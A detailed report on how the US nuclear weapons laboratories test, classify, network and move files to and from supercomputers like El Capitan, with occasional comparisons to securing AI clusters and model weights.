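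The utility that serves Los Alamos wanted a forecast of average demand for each hour of at least the next day, accurate to within one megawatt. The laboratory warned that swings of around 10 megawatts could raise its electricity costs even if it used less energy overall. To forecast that closely, operators have to know which large jobs will run and when. These arrangements date from a time when machines were much smaller than El Capitan, whose power demand could drop by more than 30 megawatts if a full-scale job stopped. On large AI clusters, whose processors also work in step, the swings can reach hundreds of megawatts.

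### Limits at Los Alamos

Los Alamos also had to expand its cooling before it could install newer machines. A project originally budgeted at nearly $100 million brought 5,200 tons of cooling capacity, about 18 megawatts, to its Strategic Computing Center, The Next Platform reported. Workers installed large pipes, pumps, heat exchangers and five more cooling towers, finishing in May 2020, three years before Crossroads was deployed. The liquid that cools Crossroads is mostly treated wastewater, which saves drinking water in a dry region, and the lab adds a detergent to protect the pipes from corrosion.

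Mission and Vision will add to the load. LANL's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) covers their processors but gives no figures for power or cooling, so it is unclear how much of the 2020 expansion the two systems will use or whether the site will need another. Los Alamos can connect Mission's sections in stages because they will not all arrive at once.

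### Reusing the site and overlapping machines

When Livermore dismantles a machine such as Sierra, it keeps what it can of the pipes, power supply and seismic bases for the next one. Sierra's cooling system used about 1,500 feet of plastic pipe, according to Mission Critical, a trade magazine. Workers join this kind of pipe by melting the ends together instead of welding, so they can alter the system in the same room as the computers. Mission Critical also describes a Livermore water loop with two heat exchangers, each able to handle 75% of the load if the other fails.

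Livermore has to keep the old machine running while it installs the new one, because a leading system takes roughly a year to bring into service and the weapons programme needs somewhere to run its calculations in the meantime. McCoy and colleagues put the necessary overlap at about 18 months, during which the building has to power, cool and support both machines. The 85 megawatts in Building 453 would cover two machines at El Capitan's 40-megawatt limit, with a little to spare. NNSA saw another advantage in this capacity, which is that Livermore could run two leading machines side by side for years if NNSA ever had to put them all at one laboratory.

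## Testing in the open before the move to a classified network

The laboratories first install a leading machine on an unclassified network. The vendor and the laboratory's staff find and fix faults, and scientists use the machine for research they can publish. After some months, the laboratory disconnects the whole machine from that network and connects it to a classified one, where it stays until the laboratory retires it. Livermore did this with Sequoia, Sierra and El Capitan, and Los Alamos moved Venado, its AI research machine, after about a year of unclassified use.

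Supercomputers need this testing period because they often arrive unfinished. When Red Storm reached Sandia in 2004, it had no management software to start it up and no working software to let its processors communicate. Sandia researchers wrote both, according to *Sandia Red Storm supercomputer exits world stage* (2012).

### Why the debugging happens outside

Many of the engineers who know a new machine best work for its vendors and have no clearance. They can study its error records from anywhere while the machine is on an unclassified network. *Dark Storm* (Noe, Ballance and colleagues, 2010) describes how Sandia did this when it attached a new storage system to Red Storm. Tests in New Mexico produced log files of tens of gigabytes, which staff sent overnight to analysts in Europe, who had suggestions ready by the start of the working day in the western United States. The teams repeated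 this cycle until the system passed its tests. On a classified network, someone would have had to review each log before it could leave. Livermore had trouble with its Meiko computer in 1994 because it moved the machine too early.

Software fixes also arrive faster in the open. El Capitan's processors depend on ROCm, AMD's software for programming its graphics chips, which was still new when Livermore chose it. Sandia News' *Stewardship beats spectatorship* reports that complex parts of Sandia's codes repeatedly crashed the ROCm compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the chip. For long stretches AMD released a new version almost every week. After each release, Sandia rebuilt a 5-million-line collection of mathematical software and checked that it still gave correct solutions. The time needed to identify a bug fell from months to days.

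Most of that work took place on smaller machines before El Capitan existed. *El Capitan Update* (Draeger, 2025) lists a series of them at Livermore, beginning in 2020 with a system built from AMD's MI60 chips and moving through two later generations to the MI300A. When test versions of the MI300A arrived in December 2023, Sandia's codes ran on the first day.

Small machines can't reveal every fault, however. When a program starts on thousands of nodes at once, they all search the shared file system for the same software libraries, which can overwhelm it and slow everyone else's work. To prevent this, Livermore uses a tool called Spindle, which finds the files a program needs and copies them to storage close to the processors. El Capitan was the first machine to run Spindle by default, and the tool needed a lot of work before it was reliable enough.

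Open science helps to find such faults because researchers are glad to run calculations that use an entire machine. In early 2025 a team led by Georgia Tech used all 11,136 of El Capitan's nodes to simulate the exhaust from 33 rocket engines firing together. The calculation had more than 100 trillion grid points and was about 20 times larger than the previous record for this kind of problem. The computing time was fairly short, and most of the effort went into debugging at full scale. In Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Gordon Bell finalist team pushes scale of rocket simulation on El Capitan* (2025), Scott Futral of the computing centre says the weapons programme benefited most from finding hardware and software problems that appear only when the full machine is running.

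The researchers get results they could not have obtained elsewhere. A Livermore team used more than 43,500 of El Capitan's processors to calculate how movements of the seafloor produce tsunamis, Thomas writes. The team did this once, before the machine became classified, and stored the results, which much smaller computers can now use to forecast a tsunami from sensor readings in 0.2 seconds. S&TR's *Tsunami Forecasting Goes Exascale* (2026) reports that the stored calculations included the largest simulation ever performed with the finite element method, which divides an object or region into small pieces, and that the project won the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing.

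Testing in the open requires demanding programs that contain no secrets. The weapons laboratories have plenty, including their proxy applications and the codes of university partners. To test a cluster the same way, an AI company would have to train models whose weights would do little harm if stolen.

### El Capitan in 2024 and 2025

Before El Capitan could join the classified network, Livermore had to certify that it was ready. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) sets out the conditions. The hardware had to be on site and substantially installed, and the basic system software had to work. The vendor had to complete its benchmark tests. Livermore had to explain to all three laboratories how their staff would get access and support. It also had to demonstrate at least three unclassified applications from the weapons programme.

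| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March–May 2024 | Compute nodes arrive, and HPE staff install them |
| June 2024 | Administrators get access; the first users follow, on an unclassified network |
| October 2024 | Livermore accepts the machine |
| January 2025 | Code teams begin launching jobs on up to about 11,000 nodes |
| March 16, 2025 | Last day of the open job records |
| March 17, 2025 | The move to the classified network begins |
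| September 2025 | Planned start of regular production |

The machine therefore spent about nine months on the unclassified network after administrators first logged in, including five months after acceptance. Salem (2024), in *Wrap up*, reported in December that senior Livermore officials had announced the date of the move to journalists on a tour.

The three demonstration codes all simulated moving fluids. Ares modelled the mixing when a lighter fluid pushes on a denser one, in an inward-moving flow divided into 97.5 billion cells. It achieved four times the throughput on 2,048 nodes of El Capitan as on 4,096 nodes of Sierra, or eight times as much per node. Marbl, also on 2,048 nodes, simulated an experiment in which a shock wave sets off swirling between two layers of fluid. Miranda ran a high-resolution wind tunnel simulation on 4,096 nodes.

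The Ares result is an encouraging sign that El Capitan could meet Livermore's minimum requirement of six times Sierra's speed on full-system problems. El Capitan could run five jobs of that size at once, for a combined 20 times the throughput of the Sierra run. But this was one problem, chosen as a highlight, and a single job spread over all the nodes would lose some speed to communication between them. LeGendre and Bertsch list the programs used in the acceptance tests, including models of the Earth's climate and the formation of the universe's structure, but don't give the results.

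### Sequoia and Sierra

Livermore's previous two leading machines followed a similar schedule. Sequoia arrived in early 2012 and completed its transition to classified work in April 2013. Johnston (2013) writes in *Sequoia supercomputer transitions to classified work* that the open period let IBM's computer scientists and the laboratories' researchers fix bugs and tune the system. Los Alamos staff simulated turbulence, and Sandia staff studied the metal tantalum. A Livermore team used all 1,572,864 processor cores to study how powerful lasers interact with plasma. Another Livermore team simulated the electrical signals in a human heart, using a code that Livermore and IBM had written together.

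Some of this work also helped the weapons programme directly. The heart code used techniques that Sequoia's national security applications needed too, and the laser simulations supported experiments at the National Ignition Facility.

Sierra had an open period of some months before entering classified production in early 2019. Neely (2019), in *Sierra*, presented results on earthquakes, turbulence, cancer biology and the lifetime of the neutron. Sierra's deliveries had begun in 2017, so it took longer than El Capitan to get from first hardware to classified work. El Capitan's nodes all arrived within about three months, and its teams had already worked through several generations of prototype.

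### What the move involves

The move to a classified network changes the machine's network connection and the storage and login services around it, but the racks stay where they are. Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025) describes El Capitan and its unclassified twin, Tuolumne, as standing in the same data centre.

Livermore warned El Capitan's users that it would not preserve their data when the machine moved. The main file system would start empty, so users had to copy whatever they wanted to keep beforehand. According to *El Capitan Systems* (England, Tomaschke and Futral, 2025), a small group of volunteers would first check that the machine still worked after the move. The laboratories would then adapt and validate their codes while the vendor continued its own development work. Other users could explore the system but had no promise of dependable computing time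 until September 2025. A machine that has passed its tests in the open can therefore need another six months before it does regular classified work.

The same briefing listed one open research task for after the move, which was to finish the Gordon Bell entries before the April 15 deadline. The rocket team ran part of its work on the classified network, with help from Livermore and HPE. Its code was open source, so the simulation itself contained no secrets. Outside research is evidently still possible after a machine is classified, though much harder.

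Sandia has published more detail about the software side, for a machine called Astra. Astra was a 2,592-node prototype that tested processors based on Arm designs, which are common in phones. Alvin and Laros (2018), in *Vanguard NNSA HQ Meeting*, planned to move it through three networks:

1. On the open network, Astra would handle only information fit for public release. The vendor would demonstrate its own software there, and the laboratory would show that it could rebuild that software itself. This stage would last two or three months after acceptance.
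2. The restricted network is also unclassified, but it can hold export-controlled codes. Permanent residents of the US needed specific approval to use it.
3. About a year after acceptance, Astra would join the classified network, for users with Q clearances or the equivalent. Sandia planned to set up a small login service there before the rest of the machine arrived.

Each step allows more sensitive data onto the machine and excludes some of the people who could help fix a fault. Monk and Ogden (2019) report in *FY19 ASC L2 Milestone 6813 Place Astra (Vanguard1) in operation* that the first two steps went roughly as intended. In the open stage, the vendor dealt with an untested cooling system and a recall of the metal bars that carry power to the racks, while the building was still under construction. Sandia's staff also learned the vendor's installation software, which they then used to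 install TOSS for the restricted network.

Installing a fresh operating system removes most of what an intruder could have left behind during the open period, but it does not necessarily clean the firmware, the low-level software stored in the hardware. Neither the Astra documents nor Livermore's readiness report describes checking the firmware before the move.

### Why the machine does not come back

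Once a machine has handled Restricted Data, any part that keeps its contents without power might hold some of it. To return El Capitan to an open network, Livermore would have to show that no drive or chip in more than 11,000 nodes still held any. Keeping the machine classified and destroying those parts when it is retired is simpler.

The clearest public evidence for this rule comes from Sandia. Sandia could not return failed disks from classified systems under warranty and had to destroy them on site, so it asked Red Storm's supplier for a special warranty on those disks (Tomkins and Camp, 2003, *Architectural Requirements for the Red Storm Computing System*). Sandia also reduced the retired ASCI Red to rubble for security reasons, according to *The Sandia HPC Story* (Ballance, 2008).

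Moving a computer back and forth between open and classified networks can also damage it. Sandia did this in the 1990s with its Intel Paragon, whose designers had not planned for it. Staff had to turn the machine off and disconnect parts of it each time. Sandia manager John Noe said in *After the storm*, a Data Center Dynamics history, that some components failed each time the machine was switched.

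### Unclassified twins

After the main machine moves, programmers still need a system where they can develop code without a clearance, and vendors need one where they can reproduce bugs. The laboratories therefore buy smaller machines of the same design. For Sequoia, this was Vulcan, a five-petaflop system where work on the heart code continued. HPCwire's *LLNL's Lassen Supercomputer Leaps to No. 10 on TOP500 List* (2019) reported that Lassen, the smaller version of Sierra, scored 18.2 petaflops on the standard speed test, compared with Sierra's 94.6.

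El Capitan and three smaller related machines each have four MI300A processors per node. The figures below for the smaller machines come from a hardware comparison by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

| Machine | Nodes | Peak speed | Peak power | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 11,136 | 2,793 petaflops | 36 megawatts | Classified |
| Tuolumne | 1,152 | 289 petaflops | 3.6 megawatts | Unclassified |
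| El Dorado (Sandia) | 384 | 96 petaflops | 1.2 megawatts | Not public |
| RZAdams | 128 | 32 petaflops | 0.4 megawatts | Unclassified, restricted |

Together the smaller machines contain 1,664 nodes, about 15% as many as El Capitan, and can draw 5.2 megawatts, nearly half the power Livermore supplied for all of Sierra. Researchers also use Tuolumne for unclassified work, so the duplication isn't pure overhead. But the smaller machines don't outlast the main one by much. Livermore had retired Sierra, Lassen and a smaller relative called RZAnsel by October 2025, and Gonsiorowski (2025), in *LC User Meeting*, told users to move their data before the file systems closed.

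A twin has the same processors and network hardware as the main machine, so a program that compiles and runs correctly on the twin will usually do so on the main machine. Sandia National Laboratories tested this arrangement with Vortex, a small machine that could run the same compiled programs as Sierra. Sandia reports that it ran automatic nightly tests of SPARC, one of its simulation codes, on Vortex, and that the code then ran successfully on RZAnsel and Sierra at Livermore.

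A twin's main limitation is its size. In March 2025 an ordinary job on Tuolumne could use at most 256 nodes for 12 hours, although users could ask for more. Even all of Tuolumne is only about a tenth the size of El Capitan, too small to show the faults that the rocket team found. Programmers also can't run classified codes or real weapon designs on a twin. If a bug depends on either, someone with a clearance has to find it on the classified side or recreate it with harmless data.

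It is not publicly known which network El Dorado is on. *Sandia's El Dorado supercomputer ranked 20th fastest in world* (Sandia Lab News, 2024) describes it as a system for building, testing and validating Sandia's codes before they run on El Capitan, and adds that it will probably do some production work too. Sandia National Laboratories' list of its computers by network does not include El Dorado, and Livermore's comparison gives networks only for Livermore's own machines.

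El Dorado seems most likely to be on the restricted, unclassified network, because Noe and colleagues described that network in 2010 as the main development environment for Sandia's programmers. That description may be out of date, however, and a machine for validating weapons codes could also be useful on the classified network. The evidence is too weak to count El Dorado as an unclassified twin.

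### Red Storm's switchable processors

Sandia's Red Storm offered an alternative to both the one-way move and the separate twin. The machine, which Cray built for about $72 million and which ran from 2005 to 2012, could switch most of its processors between a classified and an unclassified network. Sandia wrote almost all of its application code on the unclassified side but had to do much of its computing on the classified side, and it also had to give university partners access to a large machine. Tomkins and Camp concluded that switching was the only practical way to meet all these needs.

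The original machine had 10,368 compute processors in a row of three sections. Sandia National Laboratories' *Red Storm* (2006) lists 2,688 processors in each end section and 4,992 in the middle. One end was normally connected to the classified network, known as red, and the other to the unclassified network, known as black. Each end had its own disks and 256 nodes for logins and data transfer. Switches in cabinets between the sections could physically disconnect them. Operators could attach the middle section to either end, or connect the whole machine to one network.

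For this to be safe, the parts that changed sides could not retain classified data. Ballance states the rule that no switchable component could have lasting storage that the classified side could write to. The processor cabinets had no hard drives, and ordinary memory loses its contents without power. A changeover took about an hour. ASCI Red, which had an earlier version of the design, could switch without restarting, but Red Storm still could not by 2008.

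Switching let Sandia put its computing power where it was needed. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia-designed supercomputer ranked world's most efficient in two of six categories*, one researcher finished a year's calculations in a month by using the entire machine for single large jobs. In early 2008 Sandia devoted Red Storm for a few weeks to a secret project to plan how the Navy would shoot down a failing satellite. Switching also let staff upgrade one section while work continued on another.

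The switches added little to the price. The surrounding systems cost more, because almost every service on one network needed a duplicate on the other. *Red Storm Infrastructure* (Ballance, Noe and colleagues, 2005) describes separate clusters for displaying results, separate tape archives and separate servers for compiling programs. Sharing processors between the networks did not remove the need for this equipment, most of which two independent computers would also have required.

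Sandia later extended the idea to more highly classified work. Naegle (2008), in *Sandia HPC Network Infrastructure*, proposed that several isolated programmes take turns on part of Red Storm, each with its own external storage. Noe and colleagues built a version called Dark Storm and first tested it in an unclassified setting. At first they allowed only one user at a time, because the rules about who could see what were complicated. They judged that protecting the data mattered more than keeping the processors busy.

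Red Storm's successor, Red Sky, also had red/black switching, according to a 2010 presentation to the OpenFabrics Alliance. It is unclear why later machines dropped it. One likely reason is that designers moved storage closer to the processors to make large jobs faster. El Capitan has eight storage modules for each compute cabinet, which would break Red Storm's rule about persistent storage. Another likely reason is that a twin machine is available to uncleared programmers all the time, while Red Storm's middle section could serve only one side at a time. Being able to switch back is also much less useful if classified work can fill a leading machine, as it can with El Capitan.

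## The classified networks and access from other sites

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wrote in its 2025 annual report that El Capitan began regular classified production in September 2025, as planned. Many of its users work at Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico and run their jobs over encrypted lines, so the classified network that El Capitan joined extends well beyond the Livermore site.

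### Livermore's networks

Livermore Computing, which runs the laboratory's supercomputers, has an open facility for unclassified work and a Secure Computing Facility for weapons work. It describes the secure facility as "physically isolated" from the open one.

The open facility has two main zones. Most of its machines are in the collaboration zone, which users can generally reach from the public internet. This zone may hold export-controlled files, but not information about naval reactors or "controlled nuclear information" (unclassified details that the law still protects, such as security measures at nuclear sites). Both of these belong in the restricted zone, a smaller group of machines that off-site users reach through a virtual private network or an equivalent laboratory network. Some storage serves both zones.

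Livermore created the restricted zone when it opened its other unclassified machines to more outsiders, including citizens of countries the government considers sensitive, according to Livermore Computing's *Bulletin 465*. A user in the restricted zone can log in to a collaboration machine, but Livermore forbids connections the other way, according to *Accessing the Collaboration and Restricted Zones*. An intruder in the more exposed collaboration zone therefore cannot log in directly to the more sensitive restricted zone.

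The Secure Computing Facility contains El Capitan and smaller clusters such as Bengal. It can hold information up to Secret Restricted Data, including two subcategories of weapons data with extra limits on access.

A separate network, iSNSI, handles secret information that is not Restricted Data. It has its own supercomputers, including Pinot, according to Livermore Computing's *New Account Setup*. Unclassified files can enter iSNSI through a one-way link or on tape. Because the network is separate, Livermore can give people access to this information without giving them accounts on the machines that hold weapon designs.

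Los Alamos and Sandia divide their networks similarly. Los Alamos names its networks by colour, and its leading machine, Crossroads, is on the red one. The table gives rough equivalents.

| Type of work | Livermore | Los Alamos | Sandia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified, with outside collaborators | Collaboration zone | Turquoise network, collaborative enclave | Open network |
| Unclassified but sensitive | Restricted zone | Turquoise network, restricted enclave | Restricted network |
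| Secret Restricted Data | Secure Computing Facility | Red network | Classified network |

An encrypted network called iHPC connects the three restricted, unclassified zones. ASC's plan for fiscal year 2025 called for Sandia to connect El Dorado, its smaller version of El Capitan, to iHPC. El Dorado therefore appears to be El Capitan's unclassified counterpart, although Sandia was also considering it for production work.

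### How a Sandia scientist uses El Capitan

A scientist at Sandia can run a weapons calculation on El Capitan without travelling to California:

1. The scientist, who must have a Q clearance, requests an account through SARAPE, a web form that handles such requests for all three laboratories. The form opens only from the networks of approved sites, which include the weapons factories, NNSA headquarters and some partner universities. It does not open from a home internet connection.
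2. Once Livermore has set up the account, the scientist sits down at a terminal on Sandia's classified network, inside an area secured for classified work.
3. The scientist logs in to one of Sandia's own classified computers and obtains a Kerberos ticket, a temporary electronic credential that other computers can check.
4. The scientist connects to one of Livermore's login nodes, the computers where users edit files and submit jobs. Livermore accepts the ticket and does not ask for a password.
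5. An encryptor at Sandia scrambles the traffic before it enters a line leased from a telecommunications company. A matching device at Livermore decrypts it.

Livermore's own staff use two-factor login, entering a PIN followed by a one-time code from a small token. The same token works for the collaboration zone and the Secure Computing Facility, but each requires a different PIN. Sandia's staff use a similar device, a CryptoCard, to log in to Livermore's classified websites. When they log in to the supercomputers, Livermore relies on Sandia to have already checked their identity.

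A Sandia user must pass an extra check to connect to Livermore's restricted, unclassified zone. Livermore Computing requires a PIN and a code from a token that it issues. In its plan for 2025, ASC reported that the two laboratories had agreed on a way to remove this step.

Accepting another laboratory's login saves time but carries risk, because someone who took over a Sandia scientist's classified session could continue to Livermore without another password. The intruder could still open only the machines and files available to that scientist's account.

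Some Livermore users have no classified connection in their offices, so the laboratory provides shared offices in Building 453 with workstations for both the classified and unclassified networks. Livermore Computing's *Access Prerequisites* describes these offices as temporary places to work. Users from outside the three laboratories also need an account on SecureNet, a classified network that connects sites. Those who can't visit Livermore's help desk to set their first password receive one by US mail.

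### Sharing machine time

The weapons programme decided early on that buying the fastest available computer for each laboratory would be wasteful. "Rather than spend money replicating them, we want to build communications," Rich Gay of Sandia said in 2000 (Jackson 2000, *Energy links supercomputers*). Purple, delivered to Livermore in 2005, was the first machine to serve all three laboratories as a national user facility (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, *Purple supercomputer fades to black*). Sandia no longer hosts leading machines, so it depends on remote access for its largest calculations.

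The three laboratories jointly allocate time on the leading machines, in rounds called Advanced Technology Computing Campaigns. They can also agree to give urgent work priority. At Livermore, account specialists then assign users a "bank", or budget of computing time. Headquarters receives quarterly usage reports that break down stockpile maintenance work by weapon.

ASC runs a project to make using another laboratory's computers remotely feel as much as possible like using one's own. The project counts a new service as complete only when it works from each of the three laboratories to each of the other two. One such service automatically tests new code on another laboratory's computers. It was running on the restricted, unclassified networks in fiscal year 2023, but a year later the classified version was still waiting for security approval.

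### Faster lines and slow encryptors

The network links between the laboratories began with the Distance and Distributed Computing and Communication project (DisCom). In March 1998 it started a pilot that let Sandia's users run programs on the unclassified part of Livermore's Blue Pacific, according to the pilot report *DISCOM2*. For classified work, the laboratories also needed encryption approved by the National Security Agency.

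It was difficult to find encryptors that were fast enough. The traditional kind encrypts everything on a line between two points as one continuous stream. Daukantas (2000) reported in *Energy works on high-end supercomputer WANs* that Dona Crawford of Sandia told a conference in 1999 that this method could not scale to the network the laboratories wanted. The alternative encrypts the contents of each packet but leaves its addressing information readable, so ordinary routers can forward the packets and several sites can share one network. An outsider watching the line could see how much data was moving between which encryptors, but not what it contained.

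Crawford's schedule called for 100 gigabits a second by 2004. The laboratories reached that speed on their classified network in fiscal year 2023.

| Period | Capacity for classified traffic | Time to send 100 terabytes at full capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 155 megabits a second | 60 days |
| 2001–2005 | 2.5 gigabits a second | 3.7 days |
| From May 2006 | 4 gigabits a second | 2.3 days |
| From fiscal year 2023 | 100 gigabits a second | 2.2 hours |

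The 2006 lines could carry 10 gigabits a second, but each site's four encryptors could handle only one gigabit each. Naegle reported that transfers typically ran at 200 megabytes (1.6 gigabits) a second, and at twice that with careful tuning. The lines formed a ring joining Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia's sites in New Mexico and California, so if one section failed, traffic could go around the other way. The ring was very reliable, although its individual links failed more often than the older ones had.

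Small mistakes in setting up an encryptor can ruin its performance. Encryption adds data to each packet, and a packet that becomes too large has to be split. In Sandia's tests of a 10-gigabit encryptor, 1,440-byte packets passed at 9.48 gigabits a second. When 1,500-byte packets had to be split, the speed fell to 680 kilobits a second, about 14,000 times slower.

On the unclassified iHPC network, staff at Los Alamos and Livermore had to restart their encryptors every seven to ten days to prevent data loss, and specialists at the three laboratories took months to find and fix the fault. In fiscal year 2025 the laboratories planned to install 100-gigabit encryptors on iHPC and to keep tuning those on the classified network. Los Alamos and Livermore had come close to the full 100 gigabits in tests without encryption, but users may get much less with encryption.

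Even the new lines are slow compared with the computers they serve. In 2000 John Naegle of Sandia used the rule of thumb that a network needs one gigabit a second for every teraflop of computing power. By that rule, El Capitan would need 2.8 million gigabits a second, about 28,000 times the capacity the laboratories have. Users can avoid many large transfers by storing results near the machine that produced them and viewing them through a remote desktop, which sends pictures of the screen.

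Some transfers are still worthwhile. Livermore planned to send Los Alamos about 180 terabytes of digitised film of above-ground nuclear tests over iHPC. The transfer would take at least 40 hours at that network's old speed of 10 gigabits a second.

### The Enterprise Secure Network and the cloud

DisCom was built to move very large files between only four sites. The rest of the weapons complex also has to exchange classified designs, orders and messages, so NNSA switched on the Enterprise Secure Network in May 2008. It cost $60 million and had been in development since 2000, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear agency debuts highly secure network*. Linda Wilbanks, NNSA's chief information officer, called it "airwalled", meaning it had no physical connection to the internet. Users logged in with a password and a token, and staff in Las Vegas managed the network.

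Wilbanks also said that nobody had ever breached NNSA's classified networks. That was the agency's own assessment, and it could cover only breaches the agency knew about.

Brown (2011) reported in *The NNSA Enterprise Secure Network* that the network served about 20 sites by 2011, including the laboratories, the weapons factories, NNSA headquarters and the White House science office. Each larger site had its own equipment and could keep working locally if its connection to the others failed. Smaller offices relied on a shared hub for their accounts, email and files. A central service monitored the whole network for intruders.

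NNSA also built gateways to networks outside the nuclear complex:

- The British gateway served the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which designs and builds the UK's warheads. It had no direct connection to British networks. A derivative classifier, a person trained to judge whether information is classified, reviewed files before British users could collect them at special workstations. They then carried the files to their own systems on disks or other media.
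- The gateway to SIPRNet, the US military's secret network, was due to open in 2011. It would carry email, files and web pages through virus checks and a filter. This was a live electronic connection, so it relied more on software to keep Restricted Data from reaching people who weren't authorised to see it.

NNSA has since moved towards sharing computing services as well as connections. By 2024 it had chosen Sandia to build and run a "Secret Cloud Network", according to Sandia News' *Information & Security Engineering*. The service would provide email and collaboration tools to everyone on the classified network. In fiscal year 2025 NNSA launched the Enterprise Secure Network Hub, a central classified computing environment meant to speed up weapon design. Livermore is its primary data centre.

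The cloud that NNSA opened with Amazon Web Services in June 2026 covers a wider range of work, including engineering, simulation and data analysis. It will also run NNSA's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a national programme to use AI for scientific discovery that President Trump launched in November 2025. NNSA did not announce the cloud's size, where its computers are or who operates them. It also did not mention Sandia's cloud project, so it is unclear whether the two are related.

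The Amazon cloud is a precedent for AI companies because a commercial provider has helped build a service for some of the government's most sensitive data. But approval for Secret Restricted Data does not mean that the cloud can train a frontier model, and no public information suggests that it has computing power close to El Capitan's.

### What "isolated" means

The weapons computers are isolated from the internet, but not from each other. An outsider can't scan El Capitan for weaknesses or try stolen passwords on it from home, but someone with access to a classified terminal at another site may be able to connect to Livermore from there.

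Encryptors protect data while it crosses the country, but they don't stop a dishonest employee with a valid account or malicious software already running on a classified computer at one end. Firewalls, separate accounts and limits on file access have to deal with those threats. A weakness at one laboratory can put another's data at risk, so every connected site has to guard its terminals and check its users carefully.

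Some classified computers are more isolated than this. *Network Operations at Sandia National Laboratories* (Rarick, 2007) reports that in 2007 Sandia had more than 3,800 machines on its classified network and over 1,100 standalone classified machines. A standalone machine has a true air gap, but staff at other sites can't use it remotely.

An AI developer would face the same choice. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, take up 2 terabytes. A 100-gigabit line could carry them to another site in under three minutes at full speed, and even at the typical transfer speeds of 2008 the copy would have taken less than three hours. Any link fast enough for researchers at several sites to share a cluster could also be used to copy the model.

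Dividing a classified network internally can limit the damage, because access to one part then does not give access to the rest. Livermore planned to start redesigning the Secure Computing Facility's network this way in fiscal year 2025, to separate its critical services more securely.

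## Moving files in and out

Programmers write much of the weapons laboratories' software on unclassified computers and then have to move it to classified machines such as El Capitan. Files sometimes have to go the other way, such as when a vendor whose engineers have no clearance needs an error log. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory handles both kinds of transfer through its File Interchange Service, for which it publishes a user manual. Incoming files cross a one-way link, usually in 10 to 15 minutes. Two people review outgoing files before an operator carries them to the unclassified side on magnetic tape.

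### Sending a file in

Anyone with accounts on both the unclassified and the classified machines can apply to send files in. A computer coordinator approves the request, and the permission does not expire. A transfer then works like this:

1. The user connects to a transfer server on the unclassified side, usually with a PIN and a code from a token. The server refuses direct connections from off site, even through a virtual private network, so someone working elsewhere has to connect to an on-site computer first.
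2. The user copies the file into a directory named TO. The service can't handle folders, so users pack a folder into a single archive file.
3. Within five minutes, the service adds the file to a queue. It sends batches of files across the link in the order in which they joined the queue.
4. The file appears in a directory named FROM on a server in the Secure Computing Facility.
5. The user logs in on the classified side and copies the file to the machine where it will be used. After several days, the service deletes whatever is left in the directory.

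The one-way link has a stated capacity of 1 terabyte. There is no fixed size limit for a single file, but disk space and the time needed to compute a checksum (a short number that reveals whether a file has changed) limit it in practice. Livermore also has an inbound tape service for very large one-off transfers. The service has a capacity of 3 terabytes and generally takes up to four hours.

These capacities have grown a great deal since August 2006, when tape was the only route in either direction. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *File Interchange Service (FIS) Manual* from that month limited each file to 2 gigabytes, and the disks on each side held 36 gigabytes in total. A later notice from the laboratory made the one-way link the standard route in, but limited users to 10 gigabytes per file and 20 gigabytes at a time.

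### How a one-way link works

Curt Nilsen, a manager at Sandia, built a one-way link while working on arms control so that people on both classified and unclassified computers could see the same unclassified monitoring data. Sandia National Laboratories' *One-way network link keeps systems secure* describes a design in which a light-emitting diode sends the data as light and a photodetector receives it. Because the detector can't emit light and the diode can't read it, nothing can travel back, whatever software either computer runs. Livermore has not published the design of its own link.

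In an ordinary network connection, the receiving computer confirms each piece of data, and the sender resends anything that went missing. A one-way link has no return path for these confirmations, which makes errors harder to handle. *Method for transferring data from an unsecured computer to a secured computer* (Nilsen, 1997), a Sandia patent, describes sending everything twice so that errors can be found after the data arrives.

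Livermore's users get no message when a file has crossed the link, probably also because there is no return path. They have to log in on the classified side to check. The tape service does send a confirmation email, because operators work on both sides.

### What can come in with a file

A one-way link does not stop harmful files from coming in. Malicious software that reached the classified side could delete data or quietly change simulation results. It could not send anything back over the link, but it could hide secrets in a file that an authorised user later submits for release.

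Livermore makes each user responsible for keeping out "viruses, worms, trojan horses, and other hazards", and for checking that a file contains what the user meant to copy. The public manual mentions no automatic scan, though the laboratory may well run one without publicizing it. The user's own check is a weak safeguard, because a programmer who brings in a large software package can't read all of it, and anyone who planted harmful code in it would have tried to make it look ordinary.

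The 2006 rules required two people to carry out and witness every inbound tape transfer. Usually only one operator was on duty at weekends, so a user who urgently needed a file could go to Building 453 and act as the second person. The two-person rule ensured that someone observed whoever handled the tapes, but it did not involve checking the files on them.

### Sending a file out

Most users of the classified machines have no permission to send files out. To get it, a user must specify the kinds of files involved and obtain the approval of a division leader or department head. Livermore closes the account if the user does not renew it every year. The application form, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *File Interchange Service (FIS)* (2025), also assigns the user to a pool of derivative classifiers who know that area of work. The steps below come from the manual and from a guide for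 reviewers by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory:

1. The user copies a text file into the TO directory on a classified server, then contacts a reviewer from the assigned pool. They usually begin by discussing what the file contains.
2. The reviewer moves the file into an area that the user can't open, so the user can't alter it during the review.
3. The reviewer copies the file to another classified computer and reads it there. The original stays in the protected area.
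4. A second derivative classifier confirms the decision, either by reading a copy or by looking at the first reviewer's screen.
5. If both find the file unclassified, the first reviewer marks it as passed. Operators write it to tape and carry the tape to the unclassified server, which takes one or two hours.
6. If the file fails, the service deletes it and overwrites the disk space it occupied.

Reviewers must reject any binary file, meaning one that is not made up of readable characters. That rules out compiled programs, compressed archives and most raw simulation data. A file that passes still needs a separate review before the author can send it outside the laboratory.

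The rules are stricter for outgoing files because mistakes in that direction are harder to correct. An incoming file was already on an unclassified computer, so moving it to a better protected one reveals nothing. An outgoing file comes from a computer that holds weapon secrets, and the laboratory can't take it back once someone outside has copied it.

Images and films go through a separate process with specially designated reviewers. Livermore's public guides give no further details and refer users to the help desk. A separate process makes sense because a picture can hold a lot of data that no viewer would notice. A 4K image has about 8.3 million pixels, each with three colour values. Changing only the last binary digit of each value could hide about 3 megabytes and leave the picture looking the same. Resaving the image in a format that discards fine detail would destroy most of that hidden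 data, but it is not public whether Livermore does this.

### The reviewers

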